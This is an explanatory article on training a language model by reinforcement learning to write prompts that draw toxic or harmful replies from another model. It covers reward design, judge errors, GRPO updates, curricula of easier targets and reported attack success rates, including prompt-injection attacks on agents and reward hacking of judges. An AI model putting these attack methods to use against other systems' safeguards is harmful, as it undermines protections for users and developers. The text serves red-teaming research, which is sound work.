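# Training one language model by reinforcement learning to find another's toxic outputs

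## One model trained to find another's toxic outputs

Automated red teaming uses software to search for inputs that make an AI system misbehave. In one form, researchers train a language model to write prompts for a second model, and reward the first whenever the second gives a toxic answer. The aim is to find such failures before the public does. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) set out the basic scheme at DeepMind in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. Much of the later work changes what is rewarded or how to keep the prompts varied.

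A chatbot accepts any text, so nobody can check every input in advance, and hostile users will try things that the developers did not. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its Twitter bot Tay within 16 hours, after users got it to post racist and sexual tweets. Perez and colleagues recall that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one.

### Three models and a score

The method uses three models. The target model is the one under test. The probing model, which papers usually call the red-team model or the attacker, writes the test prompts. The judge scores the target's replies. It is often a classifier (a model that returns the probability that a text belongs to some category), but it can also be a general language model with written grading instructions.

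Perez and colleagues recorded an exchange in which the probing model asked the target, a chatbot running on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, for its worst pet peeve. The target replied that it had many, but that people asking it stupid questions really annoyed it. The judge used the question and reply to estimate the probability that the reply was offensive. Suppose its estimate was 0.6. (The paper gives no score for this reply, but the judge flagged 58.6% of the replies that contained the phrase "stupid questions".) The probing model's reward for writing the question would then be 0.6, or some simple function of it. Because the reward depends on whether the reply is judged offensive, even an innocent question like this one can earn it.

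### What counts as toxic

Whether a grumble about stupid questions is toxic depends on the definition, and definitions differ a lot. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) uses a narrow one, counting text that is offensive, hateful or biased, and calls the notion complex and subjective. *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) adapts 15 categories from OpenAI's usage policy, which include malware, pyramid schemes, plagiarism and a final "none of the above". A courteous explanation of how to run a scam is toxic only under the broader definition. In research on probing models, "toxic" roughly means offensive, hateful or otherwise unsafe according to a particular policy or classifier.

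Experiments measure toxicity numerically. In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) call a reply toxic when a hate-speech classifier gives it a probability above some threshold, and they report results across a range of thresholds. But Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that toxicity covers rude language in general, while hate speech targets people for protected characteristics such as religion. A probing model rewarded by a hate-speech classifier is therefore searching for replies that the classifier labels as hate speech, correctly or not.

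Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw and for years the standard instrument in the field. (It stops working after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.) Their findings are a good lesson in how soft such a number can be:

- Jigsaw's public definition requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people out of a discussion. Its annotators could apply the label on either ground alone.
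- The score runs from 0 to 1 but measures neither severity nor how common the harm is.
- Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing each change. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way.
- An abusive word in Hindi scored 0.10. The same insult in English scored 0.97.

A probing model trained with those last two scores as its reward would drift towards prompts that elicit insults in English, even though the harm is the same.

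Newer judges include guard models, which label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. Some, such as Llama Guard, read the policy as a written instruction each time they run. This makes the definition explicit, but Hartmann and colleagues observe that it also lets whoever writes the instruction choose the definition. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven leading systems on identical content and found that they differed systematically in what they treated as harmful. Some of the test sentences put a slur inside a compliment. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, where the two researchers work, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated the slur as harmful, while other systems seemed to go by the friendly sentiment. High average accuracy also does not establish what a classifier counts as harmful. *Same Sentence, Different Construct*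 (2026) examined four classifiers that each scored above 0.95 on a standard hate-speech test. One of them stopped covering immigrants because its written definition left them out.

### Training by trial and score

Supervised training gives a model examples of the right output and adjusts the model to make those outputs more likely. Reinforcement learning instead scores the outputs the model produces and makes high-scoring outputs more likely than low-scoring ones.

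In reinforcement learning, a policy is the set of probabilities by which a model chooses its actions, and the reward is the score it receives for them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of how developers tune chatbots to people's preferences, treats the user's prompt as the situation and the chatbot's response as the action. For a probing model, the action is instead the test prompt, and the target and the judge together form the outside world that returns a reward.

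Suppose the probing model can write only two questions: the one about pet peeves, which earns a reward of 0.6, and one about the weather, which earns 0.02. At first it writes each half the time, for an average reward of 0.31. A single training update might shift the split to 54% and 46%. Thousands of updates later, it writes almost nothing but the pet-peeve question. Training that finds a failure thus also tends to make the model repeat it, which causes the narrowing that researchers call collapse.

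In symbols, let π(x) be the probability that the probing model writes test prompt x, and R(x) the average score of the target's replies to x. Training tries to raise the expected reward,

J = Σ π(x) R(x),

where the sum runs over all possible prompts. To learn which way to adjust the probing model's weights, the trainer needs the gradient of J, the direction in which J rises fastest:

∇J = Σ R(x) ∇π(x) = Σ π(x) R(x) ∇log π(x).

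The second step uses the identity ∇π = π ∇log π to turn the sum into an average over prompts that the probing model already writes. The trainer can therefore sample a batch of prompts, score the replies, and average R(x) ∇log π(x) over the batch. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the gradient as the one from ordinary training on the model's own outputs, with each output weighted by its reward.

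The formula also explains why the target need not be differentiable. A function is differentiable when a tiny change in the input gives a smooth, calculable change in the output. A chatbot's text can't change smoothly, because the chatbot picks whole words or word-pieces. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most tests of whether an attack succeeded aren't differentiable either. But the formula applies ∇ only to π, the probing model's own probabilities, and uses the reward R as a plain number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the same method works when the reward comes from a physical robot or a simulator that nobody can see inside.

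Other methods use gradients from the target model, so they need access to its weights. Beutel and colleagues complain that these methods often produce text no real user would type.

### What the tester can see

Reading the target's replies is thus enough to train a probing model, though some rewards require more. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines three levels of access, using terms that AI auditors borrowed from software testing. With black-box access, the tester can send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities the target assigns to possible next words. White-box access is full access, including to the weights, and lets the tester retrain the model. Anyone with the weights can compute the probabilities, so access to weights is strictly stronger than access to probabilities,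 as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that companies often restrict outside testers of the most advanced models to black-box access.

The reward can come from three places:

- A separate judge reads the target's reply and scores it, which takes only text.
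- The target grades its own reply against written criteria, an arrangement that Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, tried at NVIDIA and that also takes only text.
- The tester picks a toxic text in advance and rewards prompts that raise the probability the target gives to it, which requires access to probabilities and is the approach of Du, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Atoxia*.

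### Counting failures

The usual summary of a test is the attack success rate, the share of test prompts whose replies the judge counts as failures. Some papers report it "at k", which counts a success if at least one of k tries at the same goal succeeds. This rate can be much higher than the rate for a single try. If a prompt works 1% of the time, the chance that it works at least once in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

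Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave this example in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, then tried something similar on a real model. They used no attack method and sampled 50 replies to each of 160 supposedly harmful requests from Llama 2 7B Chat at a high randomness setting. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. Another group had reported 31% for the same model and requests with one try each. The two judges were not identical, but that difference is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

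Errors by the judge bend the rate as well. Let α be the true failure rate, TPR the share of real failures that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. With one try per prompt, the measured rate is on average

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two targets that each fail half the time and a judge that correctly classifies 80% of the replies from each. The measured failure rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each target's replies. A reader would wrongly conclude that one target is safer.

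### Three ways to get test prompts

People can write the prompts by hand. This is slow and expensive, but people have knowledge that is hard to automate. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) mentions knowledge of regional politics and of particular languages. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) studied security challenges, a different task from eliciting toxic text. It found that automated methods were better at systematic exploration, while people were sometimes better at challenges that required creative reasoning.

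Asking a model for test prompts without training it for the task takes less compute. Perez and colleagues gave theirs a one-line instruction to list questions one might ask someone, and collected half a million. Only 3.7% drew an offensive reply, but that still came to 18,444 failures. The questions were varied, so the low failure rate is some evidence of how the target behaves on questions of that sort. The weakness is that nearly all the effort goes into questions the target handles well.

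In the DeepMind experiments, the probing model trained with the most aggressive reinforcement learning drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but its tests were much less varied. Beutel and colleagues describe this as the standard tradeoff. They say that prompting an untrained model gives diverse tests that mostly fail, while reinforcement learning gives successful tests that are nearly identical.

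Human testers are still useful alongside trained models because the two find different things. In the DeepMind study, 37 of the 100 phrases most associated with offensive replies never appeared in a large set of conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots. The people were also more likely to open with an offensive question, doing so 36% of the time, compared with at most 19% for the models trained by reinforcement learning.

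The NVIDIA experiment is a more recent test of what training adds, and its goals extend well beyond toxicity. Padmakumar and colleagues started with a small open model, Qwen3-8B, and gave it detailed instructions for writing attacks. On the training goals, its success rate rose from 33.89% before training to 85% after, and its successful attacks became slightly less varied. On goals not used in training, the rate rose only from 20.87% to 29.35%.

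That smaller gain is probably the more informative one, though it is hard to interpret. A language model counted successes on the familiar goals, using the same kind of machine-written grading instructions that had supplied the reward, while fixed programs counted successes on the new goals. Because both the goals and the counting method changed, these figures don't show how much of the gain disappeared because of each.

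### Detectors, and what a high score is worth

Those fixed programs are called detectors, which causes some confusion because the word has two uses here. It can mean anything that labels a text, such as a guard model or a program that looks for particular patterns. It can also mean the probing model, as when Du and colleagues write that their attacker detects whether a target can produce a given toxic answer. A guard model takes in a text and returns a label, while a probing model returns prompts and detects weaknesses in another model. When a guard model raises no flag, it has passed one text, but a probing model that finds nothing has shown only that the prompts it tried did not work.

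The two are often combined in the same experiment, with a guard model as the judge. The judge's labels become the reward, so its mistakes can be rewarded too. Training can raise the reward by finding prompts that make the target abusive, or by finding prompts whose replies the judge wrongly labels as toxic. The second is reward exploitation, which researchers usually call reward hacking. Random, nonsensical text can trick a toxicity classifier into giving a high score, according to MIT CSAIL, the laboratory where Hong and colleagues did part of their work. The reward alone does not distinguish a real failure from a mislabeled reply, and any conclusion about the target drawn from a trained probing model depends on telling them apart.

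## The training loop, step by step

Training a probing model means repeating one short cycle many times. In the DeepMind experiment, each cycle went like this:

1. The trainer gives the probing model an instruction, in this case the same one-line instruction that the untrained model received.
2. The probing model writes a batch of 16 questions. It produces them one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from its own probabilities.
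3. The target replies to each question.
4. The judge reads each question with its reply and estimates r, the probability that the reply is offensive. A formula turns r into a reward.
5. The trainer adjusts the probing model's weights so that high-reward questions become more likely. The target and the judge do not change.

Later work often uses a more detailed instruction. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a Microsoft study by Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), the instruction included a harmful goal and a description of an attack strategy. One probing model can then practice on many goals, and the trainer can compare prompts written for the same goal.

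### The objective

Expected reward alone is a poor thing to maximize, because nothing in it requires the prompts to be readable or to differ from one another. Most trainers therefore subtract a KL penalty:

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

- θ stands for the probing model's weights, the only thing that training changes.
- x is a test prompt, y is the target's reply, and R(x, y) is the reward for that pair.
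- E is the average over prompts that the probing model samples and replies that the target samples.
- π_θ is the probing model's current set of probabilities, and π_ref is that of the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the probing model from the start of training.
- β sets how much the penalty counts.

The penalty itself is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = Σ π_θ(x) log [π_θ(x) / π_ref(x)].

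It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the probing model puts more probability on prompts that the reference model would rarely write, such as gibberish or the same question repeated over and over.

For a fixed β, the probabilities that maximize J have a simple form: π(x) is proportional to π_ref(x) exp(R(x)/β), where R(x) is the average reward for prompt x. In the earlier example, two questions have rewards of 0.6 and 0.02. If the reference model writes each half the time, the ideal probing model writes the better one 64% of the time with β = 1, 95% with β = 0.2, and 99.7% with β = 0.1. The penalty therefore limits narrowing without preventing it, and a smaller β allows more. A drawback is that a prompt the reference model would almost never write needs an enormous reward to become common, even if it exposes a serious failure, because the formula multiplies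 by the reference model's probability.

### The DeepMind experiment

Perez and colleagues used the full-size Gopher as both the target chatbot and the probing model. The judge was a much smaller version with 1.4 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on conversations in which paid workers had tried to provoke chatbots, and it classified about 84.5% of test examples correctly. Classifiers that ignored the earlier conversation, such as Perspective API, did poorly.

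The researchers fine-tuned the probing model on 90% of the 18,444 failures that the untrained model had found. They made only one pass over the data to preserve variety, and the model's success rate rose to 8.7%. Reinforcement learning began from this fine-tuned model. The warm start gave the trainer some successes to reinforce from the first batch.

The reward was −log(1 − r), using the natural logarithm:

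- For r = 0.5, the reward is 0.69.
- For r = 0.9, it is 2.30.
- For r = 0.99, it is 4.61.

Moving the judge from 90% to 99% certainty thus earns as much as moving it from 0 to 90%. If the reward were simply r, the step from 90% to 99% would add only 0.09. With β = 1, the formula for the ideal probing model multiplies a question's starting probability by 1/(1 − r), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The multiplier is 2, 10 or 100 for scores of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. The reward therefore pushes training towards blatant failures, and just as hard towards harmless replies that the judge confidently mislabels as toxic.

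A question without a question mark got a reward of −3. A harmless exchange earned about zero, so a malformed prompt always scored lower than a well-formed one that failed to draw out a toxic reply. Bullwinkel and colleagues instead set one part of the reward to zero when code blocks, headers or numbered lists suggest that the probing model is carrying out the harmful objective itself rather than writing a prompt for the target. *Auto-RT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) checks each prompt before sending it, and penalizes and withholds any that fail, which saves queries to the target.

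Perez and colleagues weighted the KL penalty by α and the reinforcement learning loss by 1 − α. Dividing both terms by 1 − α gives a KL weight of β = α/(1 − α), so their three settings of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3 correspond to β of about 0.67, 0.54 and 0.43. These values aren't comparable between papers, because rewards come on different scales. In the table of their results, Self-BLEU measures how much the questions overlap in wording, so a higher number means more repetition.

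| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 3.7% | 42.3 |
| Untrained model shown earlier questions, mostly successful ones | 7.7% | 44.3 |
| Model fine-tuned on earlier successes | 8.7% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 |
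| Paid human adversaries | 11.7% | 48.5 |

At the weakest penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". Asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible often drew an offensive reply, so the probing model learned to keep asking. The 42.3% figure therefore mostly measures one weakness. It also comes from the same classifier that supplied the reward, so it includes that classifier's mistakes.

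With the strongest penalty, reinforcement learning roughly matched the paid adversaries on both measures, but a method needing far less compute came close. A 7-billion-parameter model with no further training, shown five earlier questions chosen with a strong preference for successful ones, drew offensive replies 13.4% of the time with a Self-BLEU of only 33.7. However, 36% of its questions were themselves offensive, against 13.5% for the trained model. The case for reinforcement learning in this experiment therefore rests on two results: it found failures with politer questions, and under the two weaker penalties its success rates were far higher than those of the other methods.

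### What later reimplementations found

Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023), in *No Offense Taken*, repeated the experiment with small public models, using GPT-2 Large (about 770 million parameters) as the probing model and the chatbot BlenderBot as the target. They tried two warm starts. Fine-tuning on failures found by plain sampling gave a success rate of 3.71%, which reinforcement learning raised only to 4.15%. Fine-tuning on failures found by showing the model successful examples gave 42.05%, which reinforcement learning raised to 68.91%. The choice of warm start thus made far more difference than reinforcement learning did. The prompts were again repetitive. In the more successful run, 83% contained the same sexual word, which was also frequent in the successful examples.

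Liu and colleagues ran a version of the method against 16 open models. Their probing model writes general attack strategies, a second model applies these to harmful requests, and the success rate is an average over the best 100 strategies on requests kept out of training. The results depended enormously on the target:

- On Gemma 2 9B, the rate was 44.85%, compared with 1.55% for simply making the harmful requests.
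- On Vicuna 7B, it was 31.95%, compared with 24.80%.
- On Mistral 7B, it was 44.20%, which is worse than the 48.50% from simply asking.
- On Llama 2 7B Chat, it was 0.50%, compared with 0.45%.

Reinforcement learning added almost nothing on that last target. The Gemma result is a reason not to read too much into a model's refusal of plain requests.

The results also depend on the settings. *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming* (2024), which used the DeepMind method as a baseline, tried five training temperatures (temperature controls how random the sampling is), two evaluation temperatures and four strengths of regularization, and reported the best model. Running the baseline only once, with default settings, may well understate how well it works.

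Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RedRFT*, rebuilt five methods, including DeepMind's, on identical code. They conclude that both the KL penalty and LoRA are necessary. LoRA freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. Their comparison supports a weaker conclusion, because for the one method they show, dropping the penalty while keeping LoRA made little difference, and only dropping both did serious damage. This makes sense if LoRA already limits how far training can move the model. They also used GPT-2 for both the probing model and the target, with prompts of at most ten tokens, so the finding may not hold for large chatbots.

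### Three update rules

The gradient formula from the previous section weights each prompt by its reward, which is correct on average but very noisy. If every prompt in a batch earns between 2.0 and 2.3, the formula pushes all their probabilities up and obscures the small differences that matter. The standard fix is to subtract a baseline b, the expected reward, and use the advantage A = R − b instead. The average gradient stays the same because Σ π(x) ∇log π(x) = ∇ Σ π(x) = ∇1 = 0, so the baseline term contributes nothing. The three common update rules differ mainly in where the baseline comes from and how they limit each step.

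**Advantage actor-critic (A2C)**, which Perez and colleagues used, trains a second predictor called the critic or value function. Theirs was a small network that predicted the final reward from the probing model's internal state at each token. If a question's reward is higher than predicted, its advantage is positive. To save memory, they trained only the last 16 of the probing model's 80 layers, but they still needed 128 of Google's TPU machines.

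**Proximal policy optimization (PPO)** keeps the value function and adds a limit. Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. PPO maximizes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where "clip" forces ρ to stay between the two bounds. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage gains nothing more once it has become 20% likelier. This allows the trainer to take several steps on one batch without running far past what the batch supports, which is useful when every new reply costs a query to the target. Srivastava, Liu and Zheng and their colleagues all used PPO. Its drawback is the value function, which *PISmith* (2026), a paper on a related kind of attack, describes as resource-intensive.

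**Group relative policy optimization (GRPO)** drops the value function. The probing model writes a group of prompts for the same instruction, and the group's own mean serves as the baseline:

A = (R − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Suppose the group has 16 prompts, of which 4 succeed (reward 1) and 12 fail (reward 0). The mean is 0.25, and the population standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The advantages add up to zero. If only 1 of the 16 succeeds, its advantage is +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26, so a success gets more weight when successes are rare.

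GRPO usually keeps PPO's clipping and the KL penalty, and is now a common choice for training probing models. Bullwinkel and colleagues used it to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate against GPT-4.1 by about 40 percentage points, to 69.5%, using single prompts on a standard set of harmful requests. A separate classifier, not the judge that gave the reward, measured success. They also report that the model's attacks narrowed to a small set of framings during training, so changing the update rule did not prevent the main problem seen in the DeepMind experiment.

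### When every prompt fails

Now suppose that all 16 prompts fail. Every reward equals the group mean, so the differences and the standard deviation are all zero. Trainers then set the advantages to zero, and the probing model learns nothing about the target from this group. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the set of tasks where this keeps happening the dead zone.

The KL penalty still applies, though. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems it had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts, and found that the penalty dominated the updates. If the same holds for a probing model, a long run of failures would pull it back towards where it started.

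*Jailbreak-R1* (2025) argues that GRPO works well with sparse rewards, meaning rewards that are almost always zero, but this is true only if some prompts succeed. When none do, going back to PPO would not help, because a value function trained only on zeros learns to predict zero, and the advantages again become zero.

How often will a group contain both a success and a failure? Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, give the formula. If each prompt succeeds with probability s, then a group of K prompts is informative with probability

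1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K.

The two subtracted terms are the chances that all the prompts fail and that all succeed. For some typical values:

| Success rate per prompt | K = 16 | K = 64 | K = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 15% | 47% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 23% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*DRIFT* (2026), which used groups of eight on reasoning problems, treats the signal as reliable for success rates between about 0.18 and 0.82. At either limit, about four in five groups are informative.

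DeepMind's chatbot was an easy target. It failed on 3.7% of questions from a model not yet trained to attack it, so 45% of groups of 16 would have been informative even without a warm start. Well-defended models are harder. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, tested requests for hazardous information, which is harder to elicit than rudeness. They picked requests for which thousands of prompts from a model without reinforcement learning had all failed, then trained a separate probing model for each request directly against the target. In 11 of 12 combinations of request and target, the probing model never succeeded.

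### Larger groups and better use of them

The obvious remedy is to sample more prompts, which the table shows helps a great deal at a 1% success rate but not at all at zero. Larger batches can also make training more stable. Zheng and colleagues found PPO more stable with batches of 256 than with 32 or 64 in most of their experiments, and *BroRL* (2025) found in simulations that larger groups gave steadier updates.

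But Burzyński and colleagues found a case where a larger group size didn't help. A rival method, whose reward comes partly from a weakened copy of the target, had failed on one goal, so they raised the group size from 64 to 256 and trained three times. None of the runs produced a success, and the probing models often still refused to write attacks at all. This was only one goal and one method, but it shows that a shortage of samples isn't always the problem.

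Another approach, called dynamic sampling, is to discard uninformative groups and sample replacements. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) credits it with most of the accuracy gain of a well-known GRPO variant, but argues that it still wastes the rare successes on hard tasks, because the updates mainly steer the model away from the failures it sampled. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) objects that the trainer must generate and score every group before discarding any, and proposes predicting a task's difficulty beforehand. Both papers are about training models to reason. The waste would be worse with a probing model, because each discarded prompt has also used up a query to the target.

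### Graded scores

If the reward can take values between failure and success, then a group of failures may still contain better and worse attempts. Liu and colleagues did this with a copy of the target that they had weakened by fine-tuning it on harmful text. A prompt earns 0 if even the weakened copy replies safely, 1 if only the weakened copy gives a harmful reply, and 2 if the real target does too. They reported the effect of this change alone on ten targets. The success rate rose on all ten, but very unevenly:

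- On Gemma 2 2B, it went from 6.15% to 25.30%.
- On Vicuna 13B, it went from 17.80% to 35.20%.
- On Llama 2 13B Chat, it went from 2.05% to 6.80%.
- On Llama 3 8B, it went from 14.55% to 14.60%.

On seven of the ten, the strategies also became more alike. The choice of copy matters because prompts that work on a badly damaged model may have little relevance to the real one. Making the copy by fine-tuning requires the target's weights, although Liu and colleagues also tried imitating a weakened target by putting harmful examples in its context.

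Bullwinkel and colleagues instead had a language model score, from 0 to 1, how fully the reply met the harmful objective, how well the prompt followed the assigned strategy and, for a probing model that reasons before writing, how focused that reasoning was. The last two scores can vary even when the target refuses everything. Their 9-billion-parameter reasoning model began with a success rate near zero, because it usually refused the task, and ended at 71%. They did not train it without the extra scores, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from those scores.

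The remaining evidence comes from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page. *Learning to Inject* (2026) had a model compare each new attempt with the best so far, which gives a usable score even when every attempt fails. PISmith kept its reward at 0 or 1 but pushed the probing model to explore more when successes were scarce, and gave those successes extra weight. According to Yin and colleagues, PISmith succeeded 95% of the time against the small model GPT-5-nano, compared with 11% for ordinary GRPO. PISmith scored zero against the much stronger GPT-5.6-Luna.

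### Easier targets first

The most convincing results come from changing the target during training. Burzyński and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the target so that it rarely refused, then blended the copy's weights with the original's in gradual steps. Training starts against the most compliant version, moves to the next version whenever a group's average score reaches a threshold, and ends with the original target. This method had a higher average success rate than direct training in all 12 combinations, with rates from below 1% to 61%, though some individual runs still found nothing.

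Yin and colleagues instead used a sequence of different models, which requires only the ability to query them. In their prompt injection tests, training directly against GPT-5.6-Luna gave a success rate of zero. Training first against GPT-5-nano and then against GPT-5.6-Luna gave 66.3% for single attempts and 87.5% when counting at least one success in ten. With GPT-4o-mini as the first target, the figures were only 0.4% and 1.4%. The probing model had learned to beat GPT-4o-mini, but what it learned didn't work on GPT-5.6-Luna, so almost all its attempts there scored zero, as in direct training.

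An intermediate target also helped with the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra. Going straight from GPT-5-nano to Terra gave a success rate of 0.9% for single attempts, while adding GPT-5.6-Luna in between gave 18.3%. Yin and colleagues therefore recommend freezing the probing model before each stage, running it against the next target, and proceeding only if it sometimes succeeds. Training against a weak and a strong target at the same time, an earlier idea, also scored zero on both GPT-5.6 models.

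Training on a mixture of goals can partly replace staged training. When Burzyński and colleagues trained one probing model on eight goals at once, direct training against the open model gpt-oss-120b succeeded 56.4% of the time on 39 other goals, slightly more than the 54.3% for their staged method. Presumably the easier goals supplied the early successes. Against the other target, Gemma 4 31B, direct training succeeded only 7.0% of the time, compared with 44.2% for the staged method, and two of its three runs almost never succeeded.

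## Rewards from a classifier or judge that reads the target's reply

Most of the rewards described so far come from a judge that reads the target's reply. The trainer has to decide what text to show the judge, what kind of answer to ask for, and how to turn that answer into a number.

### What the judge reads

The simplest judge reads only the reply. It can catch a slur, but a reply such as "Yes, I completely agree" may be harmless or toxic depending on the question. Perez and colleagues therefore gave their judge both the question and the reply.

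Showing the judge the prompt as well as the reply creates a different problem, because the probing model writes the prompt and can influence the score without changing the target's behavior. If the judge gives higher scores when the question is toxic, training will teach the probing model to ask toxic questions, even if the target answers them politely.

One solution is to show the judge the whole exchange but tell it to grade only the reply. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) instructed a language model to assess what the reply supplied and disregard the intent of the request. An author labeled 624 replies without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with it on 98.6% of them. The judge wrongly flagged 6 of 258 safe replies and missed 3 of 366 harmful ones. However, those replies came from two known jailbreak techniques, and accuracy could be much lower on replies to a probing model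 trained on this judge's rewards.

Other judges do worse. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven on Chinese safety questions and found that some relied on the apparent type of task or the user's intent. All seven missed most of the unsafe replies written as acrostics, and one flagged nearly every safe reply to several role-play prompts, problems that a single accuracy figure would hide.

The judge may also need to be given the prompt's goal, because a reply can be bad in a way that the prompt was not meant to elicit. In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) trained a probing model against safety filters at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, scored replies against particular policies. They collected 274 cases in which it had credited a success but its written explanation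 suggested a different fault. One author checked them all and found that none had met the intended goal. Even a strong judge that is given the goal can therefore still credit a reply for a different fault. These cases do not give an error rate, because the researchers selected them as suspicious.

### From an answer to a reward

Suppose three prompts written for the same instruction draw a polite refusal, a snide remark and an open insult, and the judge gives these replies probabilities of 0.05, 0.40 and 0.90. The trainer can use the probability itself as the reward. Alternatively, it can set a cut-off and give 1 to replies above it and 0 to the rest. The GRPO formula from the previous section then produces these advantages:

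| Reply | Judge's probability | Probability as reward | Cut-off at 0.5 | Cut-off at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.05 | −1.15 | −0.71 | −1.41 |
| Snide remark | 0.40 | −0.14 | −0.71 | +0.71 |
| Open insult | 0.90 | +1.29 | +1.41 | +0.71 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, training discourages the prompt behind the snide remark as strongly as the one behind the refusal. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 gives that prompt the same reward as the one that drew the insult. At 0.95, all three rewards are zero, so the group provides no training signal. Using the probability itself as the reward avoids these jumps and keeps the order of the three replies.

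In a test on one model, *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reported 88% success when the reward was a graded score from a language model and 82% when it was either 0 or 1.

Graded rewards also have drawbacks. A classifier's probability measures its confidence that a reply is toxic, so a reply can score 0.40 because it is mildly rude or because it is hard to interpret. GRPO can also magnify trivial differences between rewards. If three refusals score 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, GRPO divides by their standard deviation and gives them advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22, about as large as those for the refusal and the insult. Liu, Kemik and colleagues add 0.1 to the standard deviation before dividing, which would shrink these advantages to about ±0.09. They also discard groups whose rewards barely differ.

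The same researchers use a judge that returns a compliance score c between 0 and 1, and they set the reward to 1 − c. They count an attack as successful only when c is below 0.25. If the reply is empty or the verdict is unreadable, they set c to 1 and exclude the example from the update, so a server crash isn't counted as a successful attack.

A cut-off can also limit how far training raises the unsafe score. *DiveR-CT* (2024) treats this score as a constraint instead of maximizing it, which leaves the probing model freer to look for new prompts.

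### General toxicity classifiers

The easiest judge to use is an existing toxicity classifier. It is fast and needs no goal, and other researchers can use the same one. Hong and colleagues took their reward from a hate-speech classifier, then compared its scores with those of other classifiers and GPT-4. The scores correlated strongly, which they took as evidence that the probing model had not overfitted to one classifier. The correlation supports that conclusion only to the extent that the classifiers make different mistakes.

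The choice of classifier can matter a lot. When *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) used a hate-speech classifier instead of Llama Guard, prompts received high rewards without drawing toxic replies from Llama 2 7B Chat.

A general classifier also gives the same reward for any kind of toxicity it detects equally well, so training favors whichever kind is easiest to elicit. Padmakumar and colleagues warn that a probing model might learn to elicit only profanity, even if the classifier also recognizes criminal advice.

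Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* that if a classifier can already identify the bad replies, the developer could use it to filter them out, so searching for them adds little. This is a good argument against treating the search as a complete safety measure. It is weaker when the aim is to measure the target itself, because a filter changes what users see without changing what the model writes.

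### A classifier built for the target

Casper and colleagues proposed starting without a classifier and building one from the target's own output. Their toxicity experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The target was GPT-2-xl, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that simply continues a text. The work had three stages:

1. The researchers sampled 80,000 sentences from the target without giving it a prompt. Their general method is to group such samples by the target's internal activations and draw evenly from each group, so that common kinds of text do not crowd out rare ones.
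2. They labeled the sentences as toxic or nontoxic and trained five classifiers on the labels. Fewer than 1% were toxic, so they added paraphrases to balance the two classes.
3. They trained GPT-2-large with PPO to write prompts, using the five classifiers' confidence as the main part of the reward. A second part rewarded variety.

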